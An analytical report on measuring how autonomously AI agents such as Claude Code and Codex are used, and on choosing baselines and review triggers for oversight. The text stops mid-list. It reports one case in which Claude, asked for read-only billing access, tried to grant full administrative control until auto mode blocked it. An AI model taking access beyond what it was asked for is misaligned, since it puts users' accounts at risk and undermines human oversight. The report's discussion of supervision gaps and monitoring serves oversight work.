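# Baselines and Review Triggers for Trends in AI Autonomy

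## Autonomy indicators and what published data show

An autonomy indicator is a figure, measured repeatedly, that reflects how far an AI product works without human direction or approval. Examples are the time an AI system runs before a person steps in and the share of use in which people hand it a whole task. AI developers began publishing such figures in 2025 and 2026, as their products moved from answering questions to carrying out work. Most of the published data come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Some of the figures have doubled within months. A developer that tracks them has to decide what to compare them with and how large or fast a change should require it to investigate the cause.

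### Agents, turns and permission

An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, have the most published data of any agents. A user types an instruction, such as a request to find out why a website's payment page fails. The agent reads files, runs the program, changes some code, tests the change and stops. That stretch of work is a *turn*, and *turn duration* is the time from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session contains one or more turns.

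An agent can show a *permission prompt* before it changes a file or runs a command. The prompt describes the action, and the agent waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Users can turn these prompts off. The *auto-approve share* is the fraction of sessions in which the agent acts without a person approving each action.

The *delegated-usage share* is the fraction of use in which a person hands over a whole task instead of working through it with the AI. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a finished article and comes back an hour later has delegated the task, while someone who goes through a draft with the chatbot, paragraph by paragraph, still does part of the work.

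### From a reading to a review

A single reading means little without a *baseline*, the reference value or trend to compare it with. A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, for which readings require someone to act. Here, the required action is a *review*, a documented inquiry into why the indicator moved and whether safeguards are still adequate.

A hypothetical developer records the auto-approve share of its coding agent every month. From January to June the share stays close to 30%, so the developer adopts 30% as its baseline and sets a review trigger of two consecutive months above 40%. The share is 41% in July and 43% in August, so at the end of August the company must conduct a review. Its staff split the figure by customer and find that most of the rise comes from one large firm that joined in July, whose engineers run the agent on test copies of their software, where mistakes do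 little harm. They then check whether the company's monitoring covers those sessions, find that it misses some, and set a date for closing the gap. The product stays on sale throughout, because a review does not by itself stop a release.

The rise in this example is largely a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by shifts in who uses the product or what they use it for, rather than by a change in behaviour. If the developer had changed its definition of a session in July, the data would also have a *series break*, a point where an indicator's meaning changes, so readings before and after it cannot be directly compared.

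The invented rule is a *fixed-level trigger*, which fires when the indicator passes a stated value. A *rate trigger* fires when an indicator changes faster than a stated pace, such as more than five percentage points in a month. A *version trigger* fires when a new product version differs from an earlier one by more than a stated margin. Any such rule would naturally belong in the developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when thresholds are met.

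### Use, capability and drift

Autonomy indicators describe use, meaning what people let an AI system do, rather than capability, meaning what it can do in a test. The independent evaluator METR studies capability, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Choosing a baseline raises the question of how far use lags behind capability. The two can move separately, since users may keep a strong model behind permission prompts for months or let a weak one run unattended.

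Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with Claude, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. On that view, autonomy can rise without anyone deciding that it should. For example, one user might switch off approval prompts after a week without a bad edit, another might leave longer jobs running over lunch, and the product team might fix a fault that made the agent stop halfway. Each change is small and sensible, but nobody is responsible for approving their combined effect.

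The data fit this account reasonably well. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened steadily across model releases in late 2025. If better models were the only cause, turn length would have jumped at each launch. Because the growth was steady, reviewers who assess a product only when a new model comes out would have had no obvious moment to notice it. Anthropic concludes that tests before release cannot fully characterise how much autonomy an agent will exercise.

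### How long agents run

Turn duration is the best-known of the published series. Its headline figure is the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, which Anthropic reports as a seven-day rolling average over all interactive use of Claude Code. This figure rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic tentatively offers two explanations for the decline. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have brought in a more varied population, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

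The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and fluctuated between 40 and 55 seconds over the same months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. A developer that watched only the median would have missed the near doubling of turn length in the extreme tail. Anthropic regards the tail as more informative because it captures the most ambitious uses. The tail does seem a good guide to where use is heading, but one turn in a thousand can come from a small group of heavy users, so their holidays or a new kind of project may be enough to change the trend. The stable median is also hard to interpret. Anthropic expects stability in a fast-growing product, because inexperienced newcomers give the agent less latitude, and their short turns can offset longer ones from established users.

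The study covers only one company's models, with data from late 2025 to early 2026, and its strongest findings come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Turn duration also depends on how long users let the agent work, how hard their tasks are, and how efficient the product is, and Anthropic could not separate these effects.

OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), measures running time differently, by adding up all the time that a user's turns were active in a day. It counts pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses and discards longer ones, which mostly mean that the agent is waiting for the user. It counts overlapping turns separately, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently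 averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working round the clock, and that figure had grown by nearly 88% since April 7. Among outside users, the 99th percentile rose by roughly 25% for business accounts and about 50% for personal ones, while the median user ran Codex only occasionally.

Both companies found fast growth at the extreme and intermittent use in the middle. However, Anthropic's figure covers a single uninterrupted piece of work, while OpenAI's covers a person's whole day with any number of agents, so minutes in the two series are not equivalent.

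### How closely people supervise

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as growing trust. Part of it may instead reflect users configuring the product to their preferences, since Claude Code's default at the time required approval of every action. A change of default would also shift the share by itself.

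These numbers compare users with different amounts of experience rather than tracking the product over time. The sample covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the numbers in mid-February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users are not typical customers, and they may have been inclined to run agents unattended from the start.

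Because veterans auto-approve more often than newcomers, a change in the mix of users can also change the overall auto-approve share, which is a composition effect. If newcomers auto-approve 20% of sessions and veterans 40%, and veterans go from a quarter to three quarters of all sessions, the overall share rises from 25% to 35% even though neither group has changed its habits. An influx of new users would lower the overall share and could hide a real increase in auto-approval among veterans. These mixes are illustrative, since Anthropic gives no overall share, but the user base doubled in early 2026, which shows that the mix can shift substantially.

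Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Although the increase alone could suggest that people tighten control as they learn, Anthropic interprets it as a change in how they supervise: beginners who approve each step seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation, given in the study's notes, is that experienced users bring harder tasks, which need more correction however they are supervised. The interruption rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, and there is no agreement on whether a higher rate indicates more autonomy or less.

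Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest category of internal tasks doubled. Claude itself classified each session's complexity and whether it succeeded. The fall is consistent with the higher interruption rate among experienced customers, because that rate is measured per turn rather than per session and covers different people. The internal figures are meaningful evidence that fewer interventions can accompany better results, at least among staff who know the tool very well.

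An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between possible approaches. Each question ends a turn, so a later version that asks fewer questions will have longer turns and seem more autonomous on this measure, even if users supervise it exactly as before.

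Anthropic sees much less of what happens outside its own products. Businesses reach Claude through an API, an interface that lets them build the model into their own software, and Anthropic cannot reliably join separate API requests into sessions. It therefore examined 998,481 *tool calls*, the individual actions that an agent takes with its tools. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figures for human involvement are best read as upper limits, because Claude, which also classified these calls, sometimes detected a human where there was none. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

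### How much work people hand over

The steepest published rise is in the size of the tasks people request. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active personal-account users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This increase is twelvefold over five months, compared with "nearly tenfold" in the paper's abstract, which counts from the start of the year. For tasks of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

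The sample is 0.1% of personal accounts, drawn from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the data for February and March are incomplete. The classifier estimates the size of the request, so the figure does not show whether Codex finished the job. The share of users who made "at least one" large request can also rise simply because people send more requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 200 is always an eight-hour task. About 5% of users who send 10 requests a month will send at least one such task, compared with about 22% of those who send 50, so heavier use alone can raise the indicator more than fourfold. The actual rise was much larger, and the paper attributes it to better models and users' growing experience in assigning work. Still, anyone who adopts the series as an indicator would want to see the share of requests that are large alongside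 the share of users who make them.

A broader measure is the share of all AI output that comes from the agent rather than the chatbot. Johnston and colleagues calculated Codex's share of the text that three populations generated across Codex and ChatGPT in the 28 days to June 11, 2026. They measured text in tokens, the units in which AI models read and write. The table shows these shares alongside measures of how widely and how intensively each population uses the agent.

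| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two turns at once during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who invoked a skill during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a stored set of instructions for a recurring job, so the user doesn't have to explain it again. Concurrency, or running several turns at once, matters because one person can then oversee only part of what happens. Nearly 28.6% of OpenAI staff had five or more agents working at the same moment at some point in the week. Turns counted as simultaneous only if they ran in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

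OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and constant training, so their numbers show what happens when there are few obstacles to use, not what happens in an ordinary workplace. Token share also does not measure delegation directly. In the week before June 11, about 60% of Codex turns and about 22% of ChatGPT turns invoked an external tool, so some Codex use was only conversation and some ChatGPT use was agentic. The method of averaging matters even more. Among engineers on business accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average engineer generated only 26.8% of their tokens with it, because a minority of heavy users accounted for most of the volume. A trigger set at 50% would have fired on the first figure but not the second.

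In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, the agent's share of output rose gradually from near zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. The jump coincided with training sessions and an internal push to adopt Codex. The change was far quicker than the drift in Claude Code turns and, unlike that drift, involved a deliberate decision that people should delegate more.

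The longest-running public series on delegation is the Anthropic Economic Index, which reports on how people use Claude. It sorts conversations into five patterns in two groups. *Automation* covers directive use, where the user asks for a result, and feedback loops, where the user then asks for adjustments to it. *Augmentation* covers working through a task step by step, checking one's own work, and learning. The automation share is the closest published equivalent to a delegated-usage share.

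Automation's share of Claude use has not risen steadily. In its September 2025 index report, Anthropic put automation at 77% of business uses through the API and about 50% of use on Claude.ai, the consumer website. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, so automation was at most 47% in February. In the March 2026 edition, which covers February 5 to 12, Anthropic (2026) also reported that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic.

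The fall in automation may reflect how the index classifies work rather than businesses taking work back from the AI. During those months, coding moved from the website to the API, where Claude Code grew to a large part of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into small API calls, which the index labels as distinct tasks. Anthropic says this is why the concentration of API traffic in a few tasks stayed roughly flat despite the influx of coding. PPC Land likewise attributes the fall in automation to a shift in how the index classifies workflows. If that is correct, the indicator fell because more people were using an agent. The mix on Claude.ai also changed, as coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of winter breaks and a wave of casual new users.

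The most recent edition dates from June 2026, and Anthropic's index page shows no update after June 26. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and changed how it separates its products. This is a series break, and the edition's main text gives no overall automation share to compare with February's. It does give a score for how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic (2026) introduced this autonomy measure in the January 2026 edition, with data from November 2025.

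On that scale, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task, and the rest because the tasks differed. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. The choice of model explains only part of the difference. Among conversations that ran on the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, and Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. A new interface may therefore deserve as much attention as a new model from anyone tracking these figures.

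### Figures from inside the laboratories

Developers have also begun to report how much their own staff rely on agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by agents and employees. By August 2026, interactive agents (those directed by an employee) worked six hours for every hour worked by staff. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

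OpenAI's corresponding unit is the agent workday, which is eight hours of running time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the 3.1 figure for OpenAI's research organisation measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. Comparing it with Anthropic's 19 does not show that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much, because nothing indicates that the two companies count an hour of agent work in the same way. They could, for example, treat waiting time differently. The Korean summary attributes about 80% of the time in Anthropic's interactive sessions to waiting for a human, so a session can be open for a long time while the agent does very little.

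That waiting also suggests a limit on supervision. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. The ratio of agent hours to human hours therefore gives a rough indication of how much goes unread, but not of whether the unread part matters.

Completion rates come closer to measuring independence. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs and failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference,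 the running of finished models. Completion rates depend on both use and capability, because they record real work that researchers choose to delegate. The rate can fall while agents take on more if researchers delegate harder problems, and it can rise with no improvement in the agents if researchers delegate more checking and less inference code.

Spending is a cruder measure of autonomy. OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), put the median researcher's agent use at over $600 a day by mid-August and the 90th percentile at over $7,000. These sums rise with the number of agents, how long they work and the price of the model, and they don't show who approved what.

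### Why the indicators diverge

Each series measures a different part of autonomy, so they need not move together, and some changes push them in opposite directions. The simplest case is a change in speed, such as the fast mode for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic notes generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. At that speed, a 45-minute turn made up entirely of generated text would last 18 minutes. Turn duration would fall by 60%, even though the user had delegated the same amount of work.

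Parallel work has a similar effect. Some agents start *subagents*, helper agents that each take a piece of the task, so the job finishes sooner and the turn is shorter. Users can also split the work themselves. Suppose a person who used to give Codex one 45-minute job now divides it into three 15-minute jobs that run side by side. Turn duration drops from 45 minutes to 15, daily running time as OpenAI counts it stays at 45 minutes, and peak concurrency rises from one to three. Depending on the measure used, someone could report that autonomy had fallen, held steady or risen. "Risen" is arguably the best answer, because the person now has three agents to watch at once.

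Published indicators of autonomy already disagree in some cases. On Claude.ai, augmentation rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, which suggests slightly less delegation, but Anthropic found in the same data that users had granted the AI more autonomy. The relationship between experience and delegation also differs by product. People who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to hand over work through directive requests, and more likely to go back and forth with it. In Claude Code, however, experienced users were more likely to turn off approval prompts. These two findings cover different tasks, products and populations, so neither refutes the other. But a developer could not use the auto-approve share in its coding agent to measure delegation across its business.

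Heavy use can also be mistaken for autonomy. In a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. They could have spent those hours closely supervising every step.

The running-time figures also all leave out the least supervised work. Anthropic's turn durations cover only interactive sessions. OpenAI's daily running times exclude turns that a script starts without a person present. Anthropic's ratio of 6 to 1 excludes fully autonomous agents, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the research, points out; with those agents included, agent hours had already passed human hours in March 2026. If a team schedules a job to run every night that it used to start by hand, the job drops out of the figures when people stop watching it.

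## Choosing the baseline

A developer that has picked an indicator still has to decide what counts as normal, because the same reading can look alarming or ordinary depending on the baseline. Health statisticians face this problem when they estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would normally expect. *Excess deaths* (2024), a post from the UK's Office for National Statistics, explains that every estimate depends on a view of what normal mortality would look like, so there is no single "true" measure. *Excess Mortality*, from Australia's Actuaries Institute, adds that analysts have to settle what they mean by "excess" before they can set the baseline.

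Autonomy indicators have five main candidate baselines. A fixed past period is the indicator's average over a stated set of months that stays the same. A rolling average covers the most recent months and is updated as time passes. A named earlier version is the indicator's value under one older release. A forecast is a range that someone wrote down before the reading arrived. Current capability is the most that the model can do in tests.

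Suppose a developer estimates how many hours of human work the tasks people delegate to its coding agent would take. In June the 99th percentile is six hours. The table compares that figure with invented values for all five baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Invented value | How six hours compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period: first quarter of last year | How far has use moved in total? | 2 hours | Three times as high |
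| Rolling average: previous six months | Is this month unusual by recent standards? | 5 hours | 20% higher |
| Earlier version: the previous release | Do people use the new product differently? | 5.5 hours | 9% higher |
| Forecast made in January | Did the developer expect this? | 4 to 7 hours | Within the range |
| Capability: tasks the model completes half the time | How much of the model's ability do people use? | 12 hours | Half |

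A trigger set at 50% above the baseline would fire on the first row only.

### Rolling averages and shifting baselines

A rolling average needs little upkeep, but it can hide slow growth. Suppose the auto-approve share has been steady at 24% and starts rising by one percentage point a month. If the baseline is the average of the previous 12 months, the share settles at 6.5 points above it, because the baseline is then rising at the same pace. A trigger set at ten points above the baseline would never fire, even though the share would reach 60% after three years. With a fixed baseline of 24%, the same trigger would fire in the tenth month.

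In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the human version of this problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation did the same with the depleted stocks, so nobody's baseline included the whole decline. Pauly attributed this to what people remember and which old records they ignore. A rolling average produces the same result by arithmetic, even when everyone at a company remembers how the product used to work.

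Adding a lag is a partial remedy because it lowers the rate of growth that can go undetected. ONS estimates expected deaths from five years of data that end a year before the month in question, so that a sudden surge doesn't immediately enter its own baseline. In the example above, a one-year lag would widen the steady gap from 6.5 to 18.5 points, and the ten-point trigger would fire in the tenth month after all. But if the share grew by half a point a month, the gap would settle at 9.25 points and the trigger would never fire.

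Rolling averages also include past surges, which can hide later ones. For this reason, OHID, the government office that reports excess deaths in England, left seven pandemic months out of its five-year baseline. ONS left out six, under a rule that excludes periods when COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of deaths. The two offices differ over March 2020. If statisticians can disagree about a month of a pandemic, a developer could easily argue that a product launch or a free trial was exceptional. Because the developer has an interest in the answer, it would be wise to write the exclusion rule before a surge occurs.

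### When a fixed period goes stale

A fixed baseline can reveal slow growth, but it can become outdated when the product changes. Anthropic collected its early auto-approve figures when manual approval was still Claude Code's default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 14. In this mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so the user no longer has to approve each one.

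A developer that compared the auto-approve share after that date with a 2025 baseline would presumably see a large jump. The jump would merit one review, but the comparison would keep triggering alerts every month for the same reason, and the people receiving them would learn to ignore them.

The old baseline was already becoming less informative before the switch. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers nearly all of those rules equivalent in practice to allowing any command. An agent could therefore run most of its commands without a prompt even in a session with approval prompts switched on.

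Climate scientists deal with staleness by keeping two baselines. The World Meteorological Organization moves its standard 30-year averages forward every decade, most recently to 1991–2020, for judging current conditions. It also retains 1961–1990 as the reference period for assessing long-term climate change. A developer could do the same, using a rolling average to catch sudden changes and a fixed period to measure total change. When the fixed period goes stale, the developer can add a newer one and keep publishing the old comparison beside it.

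### Earlier versions and forecasts

Comparison with an earlier version links a change to a product decision, but small changes between releases can add up to a large one. The result also depends on when the developer makes the comparison. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracked the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length separately for two models. For Opus 4.6, it stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Comparing the two models would have shown a fall in the first week, a steep rise at the peak and almost no change at the end of April.

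A forecast lets a developer distinguish expected growth from unexpected growth. METR's main capability measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast where this measure would be at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In early March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

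The March estimate of 12 hours had not yet entered Cotra's year-end range, but it was far ahead of the path to 24 hours in December. A year-end range gives no formal signal until the year ends, so a developer that uses forecasts would need a range for each month or quarter.

A forecast can reveal a change in trend that a fixed baseline would miss, as with Anthropic's turn durations. Extrapolating the growth from late September to early January would have put the 99.9th percentile at over 55 minutes by mid-February, but it was about 42 minutes when Anthropic published. That still looks like strong growth against a fixed baseline of 25 minutes, while against the forecast it looks like a break in the trend that someone should explain. However, a developer can avoid reviews by forecasting very fast growth, so it matters who makes the forecast and whether outsiders can see it.

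### Which statistic to compare

The developer must also choose which part of the distribution to track. The median Claude Code turn barely changed in late 2025, so a trigger on the median would not have fired. A trigger on the 99.9th percentile, set at 50% above its late-September level, would have fired before mid-January.

Besides its growth, another reason to watch the tail is that people supervise long turns least. Jellyfish Research classed supervision as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 83% of turns beyond the 99.9th percentile, compared with 9% of those below the 90th.

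The 99.9th percentile can vary widely by chance because so few turns determine it. In Jellyfish's data, the median running time was 1 minute, the 95th percentile 8, the 99th 27 and the 99.9th 94. Suppose a smaller developer has the same distribution and logs 20,000 turns a week. Its 99.9th percentile then depends on its 20 longest turns. A rough calculation that treats turns as independent puts the weekly variation from chance alone between about 75 and 125 minutes for the 99.9th percentile, and between about 24 and 29 for the 99th. The real spread would be wider, because one heavy user can produce several of the 20 longest turns.

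Some of those turns may also involve very little work. Jellyfish looked at a small sample of the longest runs and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. If a customer's test system slows down, the longest turns can get longer without anyone delegating more work.

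Growth in the user base can also lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length. If the number of turns doubles because newcomers arrive, and none of their turns are long, the longest 0.1% of all turns are the longest 0.2% of the original users' turns. With a tail shaped like Jellyfish's, the 99.9th percentile would drop from 94 minutes to about 65, even though no existing user had changed anything. Anthropic's series fell much less than that as its user base doubled, so either the newcomers ran some long turns too or established users kept extending theirs.

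A count avoids this problem, because the number of turns per week that last more than an hour does not fall when newcomers add short ones. The count will rise as the product grows, but so will the amount of unattended work. For most developers, the 99th percentile together with such a count would probably be a steadier basis for a trigger than the 99.9th percentile alone.

### When the mix of users changes

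Shares are as sensitive to the user base as percentiles are. The table below starts from Anthropic's approximate auto-approve rates for new and experienced Claude Code users, but the user mixes and the later rates are invented.

| | Starting point | Only the mix changes | Habits change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users' share of sessions | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Auto-approve rate, new users | 20% | 20% | 22% |
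| Auto-approve rate, experienced users | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Raw total | 24% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Total at the original 80/20 mix | 24% | 24% | 26.4% |

In the second column, the raw total rises by six points although neither group's behavior changes. In the third, both groups auto-approve a tenth more often than before, but the raw total barely rises because many newcomers have joined.

The last row corrects both errors by *direct standardisation*. The developer multiplies each group's current rate by its baseline share of sessions and adds the results. For the third column, this gives 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 44% = 26.4%. Because the mix is held at 80/20, only a change in the groups' rates can change the figure.

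The choice of weights matters when the groups move in opposite directions. If the rate fell from 20% to 18% among new users and rose from 40% to 46% among experienced users, the standardised total would fall from 24% to 23.6% with 80/20 weights but rise from 30% to 32% with 50/50 weights. A developer should therefore fix the weights in advance and also publish each group's rate.

A developer that knows the current mix but not each group's current rate can instead apply the old rates to the new mix. In the third column, this gives 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%, so the actual total of 24.2% is 2.2 points higher than the change in mix alone would produce.

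ONS adopted a more elaborate version of this second approach in 2024. Its older method compared each year's deaths with a simple average of recent years, which gave 6,006 excess deaths in the UK for 2019. The new method accounts for the size and age of the population and for trends in death rates, and it gives 34,408 fewer deaths than expected for the same year. The new result fits the other evidence better, since the age-standardised death rate fell by 3.9% that year.

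Standardisation has two limits. A developer can only adjust for differences it can observe, and Anthropic cannot directly measure how long users have been using its API. The more serious limit is that new users become experienced ones. If the same people auto-approve more each month as they come to trust the agent, standardising by experience removes this change in behaviour as if it were a shift in the mix of users, even though the developer may have wanted to track that growing trust.

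The raw total is also the right figure when total exposure matters. With a million sessions a month, a rise from 24% to 30% adds 60,000 auto-approved sessions, bringing them from 240,000 to 300,000. The added sessions can go wrong regardless of what caused the increase, and the company's monitoring has to cover them. The count measures this exposure even better than the share does. If sessions doubled to two million while the share stayed near 24%, the number of auto-approved sessions would also double, but a trigger based on the share would not detect the increase.

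### Capability as a baseline

The remaining candidate is what the model can do. Anthropic concluded that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It based this on data showing that the longest turns steadily grew longer while its own staff made fewer interventions.

Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, so their ratio does not show that people use a seventh of what the model can do. METR's figure is the time a task would take a human, in a test with no human interaction and no real consequences, while turn duration is the time that elapses in real use.

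The difference in units could account for most of the apparent gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would do three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes. The overhang would then shrink from a factor of seven to less than one and a half.

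A fairer comparison would express both sides in human time. A language model can use the record of a session to estimate how long the work would have taken a person, as OpenAI's researchers did for requests to Codex. METR (2026) checked such estimates for its own staff's transcripts against 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two to three.

Estimates of capability are no more exact. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed. Equal ratios on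 this scale also do not mean equal steps in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Delegated tasks at the lower end could therefore grow tenfold in length and use up little of the model's spare ability.

Results also vary with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through web pages, than for software. At that ratio, an agent with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use. Models have improved since, and the gap may have narrowed, but a visual task that takes a person ten minutes could be beyond such an agent even though it appears well within a five-hour horizon. Benchmarks may also overstate horizons on real work. Naam (2026), in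 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Capability is also a moving baseline, so it has the same defect as a rolling average. If delegated tasks double in length every time the model's horizon doubles, use stays at the same fraction of capability, however long the tasks become. A capability measurement may also be unavailable when a developer needs it. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks, and its page listed no horizon for several recent models. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

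### Is use below capability safe?

If these measurement problems were solved, a developer might argue that a rise in autonomy needs no review as long as people ask the model to do less than it can.

The argument has some force when people routinely delegate tasks beyond a model's measured ability. Most of those tasks will probably fail, and someone should investigate. But a 50% horizon is a poor safety limit, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR states that a horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

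A developer also cannot simply switch to a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. The benchmark used to measure the original horizons had about 170 tasks in total.

A failure matters more when no one will catch it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone, so the paper recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. On this view, when the auto-approve share increases, the model has to meet a higher standard of reliability, even if the tasks stay the same.

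However, the older, more closely supervised pattern of use was not necessarily safe. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Even so, testers stopped so few of the commands that the results suggest a low auto-approve share is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people catch.

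The clearest objection to the premise is that a model can be dangerous on tasks that are easy for it. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. The task was well within Claude's ability, and the danger came from the amount of access it tried to grant. The task would have looked very safe in a comparison of task length with time horizon.

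When models can already do much more than people ask of them, use can rise sharply without a new model. The sudden jump in use by OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, for example, coincided with an internal push to adopt Codex. A large overhang is therefore better treated as a warning about speed than as a safety margin. A developer setting a baseline can use the overhang to estimate roughly how far an indicator could climb before the next release prompts a review.

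## Fixed levels as triggers

A fixed-level trigger fires at a stated value, however long the indicator took to get there. It is easy to understand and to check, but the value needs a justification. The argument for fixed levels has four steps:

1. Beyond some amount of unattended work, people can no longer supervise what agents do or undo their mistakes.
2. A developer can estimate that amount.
3. An autonomy indicator tracks it.
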